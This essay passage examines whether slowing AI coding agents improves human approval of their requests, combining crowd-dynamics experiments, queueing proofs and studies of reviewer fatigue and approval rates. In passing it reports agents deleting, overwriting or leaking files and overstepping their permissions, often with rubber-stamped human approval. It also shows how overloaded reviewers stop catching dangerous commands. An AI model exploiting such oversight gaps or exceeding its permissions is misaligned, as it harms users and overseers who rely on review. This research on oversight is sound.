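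Sensors on the door frame recorded less pressure with the cylinder in place, yet people got out more slowly. This doesn't fit well with the idea that pressure at the exit slows a crowd, although the sensors covered only one spot. Without the cylinder, strong waves ran sideways through the crowd, and Feliciani and colleagues suggest that these may have helped to break jams, much as vibration does in the bead hopper. The cylinder damped the waves, which probably makes people less likely to fall and be trampled, but the crowd was also denser, which raises the risk of crushing. The researchers advise against such obstacles at most event venues until there is better evidence.

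### How firm is the first step of the argument?

The first step was the claim that people get through a narrow door faster when they press forward less. Haghani and Ronchi (2023) object to how researchers and the public have turned the original simulation into general advice, in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*. Haghani also led the drill with the 60-centimetre door, so he is a party to the dispute, but several of the objections are strong.

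Desired speed is easy to understand for someone walking freely, but it is unclear what it means for someone stuck in a crowd. Nobody can therefore tell where a real crowd falls on the model's curve, and Haghani and Ronchi think that ordinary, non-aggressive crowds may never reach the part where trying harder slows them down. In the 2015 drill, for example, the researchers used approach speed as an estimate of desired speed, and even their pushing crowd reached only 0.72 metres per second, about half the speed at which the simulated crowd began to clog.

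Haghani and Ronchi also reject experiments on animals as evidence about people. They dispute the model's assumption that people in danger panic and compete with each other, which they say studies of emergencies do not support. Üsten and colleagues note that people in emergencies often cooperate. If that is right, the very forceful pushing that the effect seems to need may be uncommon even in a real evacuation.

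The drills may, however, understate the effect, because safety rules keep them all milder than a real crush. Garcimartín and colleagues expected that a small door, a dense crowd and a strong urge to leave could push α below 2, where extreme stoppages dominate. α fell that low in the robot experiments, but it stayed above 4 in the drills by Garcimartín, Pastor and their colleagues.

The first step is false as a general rule, because people who hurry usually get out sooner. A narrower version is plausible. When people are already leaving as fast as they can through a door less than about 80 centimetres wide, stopping them from pushing may increase the flow. In the two student drills, the flow was roughly 8 to 19 percent higher without pushing. The evidence that pushing causes longer stoppages is stronger than the evidence that it lowers the average flow. Even the narrower version gives little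 support to slowing agents in general, because the polite crowd, which held back the most, had about half the flow of a determined one.

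## Can a queue of approval requests jam the way a doorway does?

The second step of the argument is the claim that a queue of approval requests resembles a crowded door in the respects that matter. When pushing slows a crowd, the cause is what people's bodies do to each other at the door. The comparison therefore holds only if something in a list of requests on a reviewer's screen has the same effect.

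### Matching the parts

| At the door | In the approval queue | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| A person who wants to leave | An approval request | Fairly good, but the reviewer should refuse some requests |
| The door | The reviewer | Fairly good, but a reviewer can speed up or slow down, while a door keeps its width |
| People still in the room | Requests still waiting | Good |
| Desired speed | How fast the agents work, or how many there are | Poor, because a faster agent files more requests |
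| Pushing from behind | Reminders and a visibly growing backlog | Partial, because these act on the reviewer and not on other requests |
| Friction between bodies | Nothing in the queue itself | None |
| A clog | A review that takes unusually long | Partial, because it lasts no longer when more requests are waiting |

Desired speed is the hardest part to match. Most of the simulations start with everyone in the room, so a higher desired speed makes the same 200 people push harder without adding anyone. A faster agent finishes its tasks sooner and files more requests. If ten agents that don't wait for answers start working twice as fast, they file 60 requests an hour instead of 30, but the pressure from each request stays the same. The equivalent at a door would be twice as many people arriving an hour at the same walking pace.

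Adding agents has the same effect as speeding them up, because both increase the number of requests. Pressure on the reviewer to answer is closer to pushing in a crowd, but slowing the agents reduces that pressure only indirectly, by keeping the backlog short. The advice about agents therefore changes how many requests arrive, unlike the advice to a crowd, which changes how hard a fixed number of people push.

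Another difference is that an agent will often return with a new request after a decision, while a person who gets through the door does not come back. Agents resemble the vibrating robots that the researchers returned to the arena in this respect.

### The missing friction

After their experiments with people, sheep and glass beads, Pastor and colleagues proposed four conditions that a system must meet to show the slower-is-faster effect:

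- separate particles move under a driving force;
- they have to pass through a constriction;
- friction between them allows a clog to hold together;
- some supply of energy can break the clog and restart the flow.

Without energy to break the arches, the first lasting clog ends the flow. Pastor and colleagues cite a silo that other researchers tested under different strengths of gravity. Nothing broke the arches there, so the researchers could compare only the flow before a clog, which was faster under stronger gravity.

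Approval requests are like people at a doorway in that they are separate items passing through a constriction, which here is the reviewer. It is doubtful, though, that they have a driving force like the pushing of a crowd. Agents add requests to the queue, but nothing then pushes them forward. Each request moves up when the reviewer finishes with the one in front.

A queue of approval requests has no friction. The requests are records in a list, so they can't press against each other, and taking the first one from a list of 80 is as easy as taking it from a list of eight. In the grid model of a crowd, people could block each other even without squeezing, because several could try for the same square and all lose their turn. This can't happen in a first-come-first-served queue, because the order of arrival determines which request comes next.

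A difficult request delays everything behind it, as a clog does, but the length of the review doesn't depend on how many requests are waiting. If a reviewer needs half an hour to assess a plan for rebuilding part of a program, it takes half an hour whether three requests are waiting or 80. Among the robots, clogs lasted longer when the crowd was larger, and in the simulations people's own pushing held the arches together. A slow review also ends without any outside energy, when the reviewer reaches a decision.

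Pastor and colleagues restrict their finding to individuals competing to get through a constriction where pressure and friction dominate, so their experiments can't support the claim that approval queues behave the same way.

### Jams without friction

Friction may not be the only way to produce the effect. Gershenson and Helbing (2015), in *When slower is faster*, collect examples from road traffic, factories, fishing and other fields. Their four necessary conditions don't mention friction or even a constriction:

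1. The system has an instability.
2. Something amplifies it, sometimes in a cascade.
3. The system moves into a new, stable state that is less efficient.
4. In that state the system is overloaded.

Gershenson and Helbing give the example of a busy motorway. When one car slows down, each driver behind tends to brake harder than the one ahead, which creates stop-and-go waves. These waves can reduce the road's capacity by 30 percent, even without a collision. A lower speed limit can shorten journeys because it makes the cars' speeds more alike, which delays the breakdown. Gershenson and Helbing acknowledge that the idea may seem too simple, since it requires little more than an efficient state and a worse one. Still, their list of conditions is useful for checking whether a plain approval queue could behave like the motorway.

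If a reviewer can decide 20 requests an hour and receives 30, the queue is overloaded and unstable, in the sense that its backlog keeps growing. But the growth doesn't speed up. The backlog rises by 10 requests every hour because the reviewer keeps deciding 20 an hour throughout. If arrivals later drop to 15 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 5 an hour until it is gone, because the queue has no slower state to get stuck in.

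In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) study computer services that stay slow long after the cause of the slowdown has passed. They point out that the standard queue with one server, random arrivals and random service times can't stay slow in this way. It grows while arrivals exceed capacity, but once arrivals fall below capacity, even a very long queue empties in a time proportional to its length.

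The queue can get stuck if one rule is added, that clients resend unanswered requests. Alvaro and colleagues simulate a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds resends its request, up to three times. The arrival rate jumps to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returns to 9.5, but the queue stays full for at least another 600 seconds. With more than about 90 requests ahead of it, each new request waits over 9 seconds, so its sender has stopped waiting and sent a copy by the time the server reaches it. The server spends almost all its time on these abandoned requests, and the copies keep the queue long.

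Engineers call this a retry storm, and it meets all four broader conditions. When Alvaro and colleagues slowed arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second, the queue cleared quickly, so a queue can show the slower-is-faster effect without friction.

But slowing down may not be the best cure. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a similar service that can handle 35 requests in each time step and normally receives 30, with unanswered requests sent again every four steps. After a small surge, the service recovers and briefly completes more requests than usual. After a larger one, the backlog grows without end. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find that longer and longer gaps between repeats prevent the failure, but they prefer to have the server handle original requests before repeats, which can also prevent it without making anyone wait longer to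 try again.

An approval queue could get stuck in this way only if waiting produced more requests. An agent that stops at a prompt in Claude Code doesn't send the same request again. Extra requests might appear if a gate gave up after ten minutes and let the agent ask again, or if an agent tried a different command whenever the first got no answer. Software can recognise identical requests and show the reviewer only one, but different commands with the same purpose are harder to detect. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, raise a similar possibility for AI-assisted work in general, where long delays lead people to make repeated contacts, which prolong the delays. Their model assumes a fixed arrival rate, and they leave this question to later research.

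### Why holding requests back cannot bring a decision forward

For a queue without such feedback, a short proof shows that a limit can't speed up decisions. Suppose that one reviewer handles requests in order of arrival. Let A(n) be the time when request n arrives, S(n) the time its review takes, and D(n) the time when the reviewer decides on it. Then:

D(n) = max(A(n), D(n−1)) + S(n)

The reviewer can start on request n only after it has arrived and the previous review is finished. The "max" is the later of these two times, and adding the review time gives the decision time.

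If three requests arrive at minutes 0, 2 and 4 and each review takes 3 minutes, the decisions come at minutes 3, 6 and 9. A limit that spaces the arrivals at 0, 3 and 6 doesn't change the decision times, but no request has to wait. A stricter limit that spaces them at 0, 5 and 10 moves the decisions to 3, 8 and 13, because the reviewer is idle between requests.

The proof covers every pattern of arrivals, provided that the limit delays some requests, makes none arrive earlier, and leaves their order and review times unchanged.

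1. The first decision comes at A(1) + S(1). If A(1) is later or unchanged, so is the decision.
2. Now suppose that decision n−1 comes no earlier than it would have without the limit. Request n doesn't arrive earlier either, so the later of the two times can't move forward, and adding the same S(n) gives a decision that is no earlier than before.
3. Step 2 carries the result from the first decision to the second, from the second to the third, and so on through the whole queue.

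So at any moment, the reviewer has made no more decisions with the limit than without it. *Order Optimal Information Spreading Using Algebraic Gossip* (2011), a paper on how messages spread through networks, proves the same result for random service times under the heading "Later arrivals yield later departures".

The proof applies when the requests stay in the same order. If a limit holds back only one agent, the others' requests move up and get earlier decisions. The reviewer still doesn't finish the whole set any sooner, because the total reading is the same and none of it can begin earlier.

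Adding reviewers doesn't change this. Lelarge, in *Tail asymptotics for monotone-separable networks*, describes a broad class of queueing systems in which delaying arrivals never makes the last job finish sooner. The class includes systems with several servers sharing one queue and systems with consecutive stages, such as a check by a colleague followed by one from a security specialist.

A limit can shorten the time that requests spend in the queue. *On Large Delays in Multi-Server Queues with Heavy Tails* (Foss and Korshunov, 2011) compares two queues with the same service times but different gaps between arrivals. Its bound implies that if no gap gets shorter, no request waits longer than before, however many servers share the queue.

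### A day with 30 requests an hour

The earlier example, with 30 requests an hour and 3 minutes for each review, shows how much waiting a limit can prevent. If the requests arrive evenly, one comes every 2 minutes, so each waits a minute longer than the one before it. By the end of the eight-hour day, 240 requests have arrived and the reviewer has decided 160, which leaves the backlog of 80 and the four-hour wait.

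A result called Little's law connects the length of a queue with the time spent in it:

L = λW

Little's Law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in the system, λ is the average arrival rate, and W is the average time an item spends there, including its own review. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a simple reason for the law: an item waiting in the queue counts towards L while also adding to its own time in the system. The law holds exactly over a finite period, even if items are still waiting at the end, as long as W counts only the time spent within that period.

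In the example, the number of requests in the system climbs steadily from 0 to 80, so the average, L, is about 40. Dividing L by 30 arrivals an hour gives an average time in the system, W, of 80 minutes, counting only time within the working day. If the reviewer stayed four more hours to clear the backlog, W would be about two hours.

Little's law also holds for any order of service. If every review takes 3 minutes, always taking the newest request first would not change the backlog or the average wait. The day's last arrival would get an answer within minutes, but 80 older requests would still have no answer at the end of the day.

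A limit of 20 evenly spaced requests an hour brings in one request every 3 minutes, just as the reviewer becomes free. The reviewer still makes about 160 decisions, and almost nothing waits. This works only if the timing is nearly perfect. When gaps or review times vary, the reviewer is sometimes idle, so the total falls somewhat below 160. At other times requests pile up, and there is no spare capacity to clear them.

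A limit of 18 leaves some spare capacity. For random arrivals, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for the average wait before review begins:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, 18/20 = 0.9. The variability c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their average. It is 1 if review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. The average wait is then 9 × 1 × 3 = 27 minutes.

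This is a long-run average, so waits would be shorter on a day that starts with an empty queue. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, c would be 0 and the average wait would halve to 13.5 minutes. Bursts of requests lengthen the average wait, and a limiter that releases requests at even intervals shortens it.

| Agents' requests | Arrivals in 8 hours | Decisions in 8 hours | Wait before review |
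|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, 30 an hour | 240 | 160 | rises to about 4 hours |
| Limit of 20, evenly spaced | 160 | about 160 | almost none if every review takes 3 minutes |
| Limit of 18, random arrivals | about 144 | about 144, less the few still waiting | 27 minutes on average in the long run |

Waits rise steeply as the reviewer's spare time runs out. Under the same assumptions, raising the limit from 18 to 19 would allow 8 more requests a day but increase the average wait from 27 to 57 minutes. Gershenson and Helbing describe a packaging plant with a similar problem. One of its central machines often broke down, so the plant ran it at full speed whenever it worked, which filled the storage buffer and made the whole operation inefficient. They attribute the inefficiency to the sharp rise in processing times as a buffer fills up.

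A shorter queue doesn't always help. If the agents still finish 30 changes an hour and the limit holds back ten of them each hour, those changes wait at the limit instead of at the reviewer. By the proof, none of them gets a decision sooner. It does help if the agents start fewer tasks or spend the time on work that needs no approval.

### When agents wait for each answer

Agents that stop until the reviewer answers can't build up a backlog of 80, because ten agents can have at most ten requests in the queue. Suppose that each works for 20 minutes, files a request and waits. The reviewer is always busy and decides 20 requests an hour. Little's law, applied to all ten agents, gives the length of a full round of work, waiting and review:

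10 agents ÷ 20 decisions an hour = half an hour

Of these 30 minutes, the agent works for 20 and the review takes 3, which leaves 7 minutes of waiting. If a new model does the same work in 10 minutes, the agent waits 17 minutes instead, and the round still takes 30 because the reviewer is no faster. Slowing the agents down again would cut the wait back to 7 minutes, but the reviewer would make the same number of decisions.

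Removing agents has much the same effect. With eight of the original agents, a round takes 24 minutes, including only one minute of waiting, and the reviewer still decides 20 requests an hour. With seven, the reviewer is sometimes idle. These figures assume that working and review times don't vary. In practice they do, so a few extra agents help keep the reviewer busy.

### What would have to change

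A limit therefore shortens waits but doesn't increase the number of decisions, unless a heavy load changes the requests or the reviewer. Reid and colleagues say that when the load exceeds reviewers' capacity, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Of these, only adding reviewers increases the number of decisions in the basic queue.

Requests can go out of date while they wait. If two agents have edited the same file, for example, approving one change can make the other out of date. Such conflicts become more likely as more changes wait, and each one can require a second review. This would be a kind of friction between requests, although it comes from the content of the work and not from the queue.

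Holding requests back could also save time if it lets the reviewer handle similar ones together. Gershenson and Helbing note that traffic lights can move more cars by making them wait, because each green light then serves a whole group and less time is lost to switching. Suppose the reviewer uses one of the 3 minutes for each review to recall what the project is about. Five requests from the same project would then take 11 minutes together instead of 15, which raises capacity from 20 to about 27 requests an hour. This gain would come from the grouping, which a plain rate limit doesn't provide.

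The reviewer may also spend less time on each request when too many arrive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the limit on careful review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L here is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. In the example, 240 requests at 3 minutes each need 720 minutes, and the reviewer has 480. Either a third of the requests get no review that day, or each gets 2 minutes instead of 3.

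A reviewer who cuts every review to 2 minutes decides all 240 requests and clears the backlog. Here a heavy load raises throughput, the opposite of a jam, but the reviewer probably misses errors. A limit would then reduce the number of decisions but might improve them. If the load instead tires the reviewer so that each review takes longer, a limit could also increase the number of decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred, and argues that the second will end up approving without reading. Whether slowing the agents increases the number of decisions therefore depends on how reviewers respond to a heavy load.

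## What does a heavy load of requests do to the people reviewing them?

A heavy load can change how fast reviewers work. It can also change their scrutiny, meaning the share of unacceptable requests that they refuse. For an approval gate, losing scrutiny matters more than losing speed and is harder to notice.

### A gate has to refuse some requests

A door can be judged well by how many people leave through it, but the number of decisions a reviewer makes doesn't show whether they stopped the requests they should have.

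Suppose that 12 of the 240 requests the reviewer receives in a day are harmful. At 3 minutes each, the reviewer decides 160 requests, including about 8 of the harmful ones. If scrutiny is 75 percent, the reviewer refuses 6 of these 8 and approves 2, while the other 4 harmful requests remain in the queue. If the reviewer instead spends 2 minutes on each request, and this lowers scrutiny to 50 percent, the reviewer decides all 240 requests, refusing 6 of the harmful ones and approving the other 6.

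The scrutiny figures are invented, but they show why the problem is easy to miss. Throughput rose by half, the backlog disappeared, and the reviewer refused as many requests as before. Only the number of harmful approvals changed, from 2 to 6, and nobody sees those until something goes wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses this in a formula:

errors that pass = V · p · (1 − d)

V is the number of outputs, p is the share that contain an error, and d, or scrutiny, is the share of those errors that reviewers detect. An organisation learns only of the V · p · d errors that its reviewers catch. If V rises while d falls, the number of caught errors can stay the same while more errors get through.

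A jam in an approval queue also has different consequences from one in a fire. People stuck behind a blocked door are in danger, but a harmful command can't do anything while it waits for approval, so a backlog causes delays without disabling the safeguard.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic measured scrutiny directly in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

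The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

People refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with the length of the session.

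This decline is consistent with approval fatigue but does not prove it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when each tester saw the command or how many testers were in each group. Testers who clicked quickly reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more testers who were careless from the start.

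Load can't be the main reason for the low overall figure either, because people approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If these testers behaved like ordinary users, a limit that kept reviewers as attentive as they were at the start would still let them approve most dangerous commands.

The reviewers may have taken less care than usual, because the code and projects were not their own and they had little to lose by approving a bad command. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated might be expected to take more care. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting the automated alternative. The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100 percent, so a full comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that the reviewers and the automated check each blocked.

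Independent support comes from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that overstepped what the agent should have done had a person's explicit approval, according to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*

### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues describe users in this position as "OK-button machines". A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. The rate is worrying mainly because people in the test approved most of the commands they should have refused.

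Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of command prompts. One reason may be that plans come up far less often. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap does not measure a difference in attention alone.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

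### What programmers report about their own reviewing

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own behaviour. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

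The interviews suggest several reasons why reviewers became less careful. One person blamed the number of requests: "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". The same person had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another said they had three hours to deliver something, so they read nothing and tested the result afterwards. A limit on agents might help with the number of requests, but it wouldn't extend the deadline and could leave less time to meet it.

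People also pay more attention to some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle many prompts, but it works only if the reviewer still reads each prompt well enough to notice that a request is unusual.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, such as by deleting, overwriting or leaking them, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports include confirmed accidents, demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet caused harm. Failures of user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions went ahead on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.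 In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt left out information users needed.

One of the uninformative prompts asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. A reviewer would have to open the file to judge the risk, no matter how long they looked at the prompt. Extra time improves scrutiny only if the reviewer can use it to find out what an action will do. Public reports can't show how often review fails, since few people report the bad commands they refused.

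### Hospital staff speed up, then slow down

These studies provide a lot of evidence about scrutiny but little about how many requests people decide per hour. Hospitals have better data on speed. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) covers two groups of workers at an American teaching hospital and separates their current load from the load that had built up beforehand.

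One group was transporters, who move patients between departments. Across about 17,000 trips averaging 13 minutes, a 20 percent increase in the share of transporters who were busy made trips about 3 percent faster. But trips took about 0.9 percent longer if the load had been 10 percentage points above the expected level for the previous four hours. Managers also reported that transporters visibly slowed towards the end of busy shifts.

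The other group worked in a heart and chest surgery unit with 2,740 patients in the study. The researchers measured load by the share of beds in use and speed by how long patients stayed. A 10 percent rise in load, for example from 78 to 86 percent of beds, shortened the average stay by about 20 percent. Each percentage point of extra load during the previous week lengthened it by about 2 percent. Taken together, the two estimates mean that a unit that stayed at the higher load for a week would lose almost all of its gain, leaving stays only about 2 percent shorter than normal.

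Sustained load also came with more deaths. When the load over the previous week was 10 percentage points higher than expected, the share of patients who died in hospital was about 2.2 percentage points higher, against an average of 6.8 percent. The current load had no significant effect on deaths in hospital, but it did lead to earlier discharges, which came with a small increase in deaths during the following month. Kc and Terwiesch adjusted for each patient's medical risks, but an observational study of one hospital can't rule out other differences between busy and quiet weeks.

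If reviewers respond the same way, a short burst of requests would make them faster and only a long overload would slow them down. A rate limit would then reduce the number of decisions in the first hour but could increase it over a day or a week. But the transporters' slowdown was small, and hospital work differs from reading requests. Transporters walk for hours, and medical complications as well as slow staff can lengthen a patient's stay.

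Berry Jaeker and Tucker (2017), in *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found a more complicated pattern in two years of data from 203 California hospitals. As hospitals filled up, patients at first stayed longer. Beyond a certain occupancy, staff shortened stays by discharging patients early to make room. Above 93 percent occupancy, stays grew longer again.

In that last stage, a fuller hospital takes longer over each patient. The data suggest that this is because the patients who remain need more care than those who could go home early, rather than because of the slower-is-faster effect, which it resembles. A reviewer who decides the easy requests first would produce a similar pattern, because the difficult ones left at the end take longer even if the reviewer isn't tired. Limiting the agents wouldn't save time in that case, since the difficult requests need the same amount of reading whenever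 they arrive.

### Patent examiners with less time for each application

Patent examination is a closer comparison than hospital care, because examiners are supposed to refuse some of what they receive. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested what happens when examiners have less time. Examiners at the US Patent Office spend 19 hours on an application on average. Each rise in pay grade cuts the time allowed by roughly 10 to 15 percent, so a senior examiner has about half as long as a junior one.

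Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions, using more than a million patent applications decided between 2002 and 2012. This avoids comparing strict examiners with lenient ones. They also accounted for years of experience and made use of promotions that raise pay without reducing the time allowed per application. The patent office generally assigns applications to examiners at random within a technical field, so senior examiners should not be getting better inventions than junior ones.

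As the time examiners had for each patent application fell by about half, the share granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions. They also refused fewer applications for obviousness, which takes especially long to show because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources. The extra patents appear to have been weaker, since their inventors were less likely to also obtain patents in Europe and Japan.

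Patent law helps explain why examiners with less time approve more applications instead of making random errors. An application counts as valid unless the examiner gives reasons against it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent. A command prompt has the opposite rule, since nothing runs until the user agrees, but in practice approving is still easier because refusing normally interrupts the agent's work.

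This is the best evidence here that a shortage of time lowers scrutiny. Examiners with less time cut back on the slowest parts of the work, as people who had to finish sooner would, rather than simply becoming tired and inattentive. The time scale is very different from that of approving a single command, but closer to that of reviewing a long plan or a large code change.

### Does a visible queue make people hurry?

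The patent office tells its examiners how quickly to work. A reviewer of AI agents may have no such target, but can see the requests piling up. If seeing a long queue makes people hurry, keeping the queue short or hiding it might help them review requests more carefully.

*Humans Are Not Machines* (Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha, 2018) studied people who played supermarket cashiers on a computer. For each customer, they moved five sliders to match the prices of five items. Three simulated cashiers worked alongside them. Participants who earned a flat fee worked more slowly when they could not see how long the queue was.

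This result warrants some caution because another finding from the same experiments did not replicate. The experiments found that cashiers were slower when they all shared one queue than when each had their own. Among 113 online participants, the typical time per customer was 18.0 seconds with a shared queue and 15.6 with separate ones. *Replication Report for “Humans Are Not Machines”* (Long and Tong, 2023) describes two attempts to repeat that comparison, each with about 250 people. The times were nearly equal in both, at 21.9 and 21.7 seconds in one attempt and 24.2 and 24.6 in the other. Participants in the new experiments were slower overall and received higher pay, which may have affected the outcome. The replications did not test the effect of seeing the queue, so they do not show that finding to be wrong.

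Experiments in *Social Queues (Cues)* found that customers also hurry when others are waiting, even though they then enjoy their own purchase less. They hurry out of concern for the other people, and hurry less if they have had to wait themselves. Reviewers may not feel the same concern for software agents, although they might for colleagues who need the agents' work. Neither study shows how hurrying affects scrutiny, because the cashiers and customers did not have to decide whether to refuse anything.

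### Requests per hour or requests in total?

Slowing agents can improve scrutiny only if scrutiny depends on the pace of requests. Suppose a reviewer has 120 requests to decide. Cutting the pace from 30 an hour to 15 gives the reviewer 4 minutes for each request instead of 2, but the work takes eight hours instead of four. If mistakes come from having too little time, the slower pace should help. If attention declines with each decision, the slower pace helps only if the gaps between requests let the reviewer recover, because the hundredth request still comes after 99 others.

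The share of dangerous commands a reviewer catches could depend a lot on whether breaks restore attention. Suppose, using the figures from Anthropic's test, that a reviewer catches 17 percent of the dangerous commands among the first 50 requests and 5 percent of those after that. In a single run of 200 requests, the reviewer catches 8 percent on average, however fast the requests arrive. In four runs of 50, with breaks that restore attention completely, the reviewer catches 17 percent. The test can't show which case is more realistic, because longer sessions contained more prompts and presumably also lasted longer, and Anthropic did not vary the pace separately.

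The patent evidence supports the idea that pace matters, while the slowdown and the deaths in the surgery unit point to load that builds up over time. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates several kinds of load in a study of how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to nearly 1.3 million computer reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10 percent less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

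Clinicians' responses did not vary with the number of visits they had in a year, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over the months after their introduction. So responses depended on how many reminders arrived together and how repetitive they were, not on the total a clinician had seen. But yearly totals are weak evidence about tiredness within a single day, and ignoring a reminder can be the right decision. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

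If programmers are like these clinicians, a simple rate limit may not solve the problem. Halving an agent's speed gives the user more time between prompts, but the user still has to answer the same number for each task, and they are just as repetitive.

Rare dangers are also harder to catch. Live Science's *Airport Security Unlikely to Spot Hard-to-Find Weapons* describes an experiment in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 7 percent of the weapons when half of the bags contained a gun or knife, but 30 percent when only 2 percent of the bags did. Wolfe, one of the researchers, explained that people give up a search sooner when they are less likely to find something.

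Dangerous commands are presumably rare, so a user who approves 50 harmless prompts may learn that there is no point in reading the next one. The user would then read less carefully as requests accumulated, even without being tired. A night's sleep would not undo what the user had learned. Slowing the agents down would not help either, because the same small share of their requests would be dangerous.

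The best remedy therefore depends on why scrutiny falls:

| Reason for low scrutiny | Would the same requests at a slower pace help? | Would a break help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time for each request | Yes, if the reviewer uses the extra time | Not if the requests pile up meanwhile |
| Tiredness after many decisions | Only if the gaps are long enough to rest | Yes |
| Experience that nearly all requests are harmless | No | Probably not |
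| A prompt that hides what the command does | Only if the reviewer investigates | No |

Breaks help in some monitoring tasks. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied radar operators' attention in the 1940s, found that short breaks restored performance. The European Union allows airport baggage screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but this rule doesn't limit how fast they work. The evidence behind the rule is thin. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time.

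The effect of working longer may also depend on pace. In some studies of baggage screening, people detected fewer threats the longer they worked, and their detection declined faster under a high load. A slower pace might therefore keep reviewers attentive for longer, although they would still need breaks. An experiment could test this for approval requests by giving one group 100 prompts in an hour, a second group the same 100 over four hours, and a third group 25 in an hour. If the second group caught a larger share of dangerous commands than the first, spreading requests out would be worthwhile. If only the third group did, reviewers would need fewer requests rather than a slower pace.

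## When does slowing agents get more work approved correctly?

If every review takes a fixed time, limiting agents cannot make decisions come sooner. But slowing the agents could get more work approved correctly if a long queue makes each request take more human time. A reviewer facing a backlog may hurry and miss more errors, which someone has to repair later. Requests may also go out of date while they wait. Both problems create work for people that a shorter queue would have avoided.

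### Errors that come back as repairs

Bartolucci and Vivo include the repairs in their model of a queue. A reviewer spends a time r checking each piece of work that an AI has prepared. The chance that it contains an error which the reviewer misses is p(r):

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · exp(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance that an error gets through with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks, and κ is the reviewer's skill. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so the first minute of review catches more errors than the fifth.

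A missed error returns to the same people as rework, which takes them a further time R. On average, each request therefore costs:

human time per request = r + p(r) · R

How long requests wait depends on both this average and how much the time per request varies, which the formula for the average wait includes as the variability c. Most requests take only the review time, but a few also need a long repair, which delays every request behind them. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking the AI's version takes half an hour, and repairs after the 15 percent of checks that miss an error bring the average to 0.85 hours. The AI saves time on average, but tasks wait longer than they would if people did everything by hand, unless more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Above that rate, the manual queue is so close to its capacity that the time saved matters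 more than the added variability.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how long a reviewer ought to spend on each item. Suppose the reviewer glances at it and puts the chance of an error at π. A missed error costs K, and each unit of review time costs θ, because it keeps other work waiting. Taking p∞ as zero, the best review time is:

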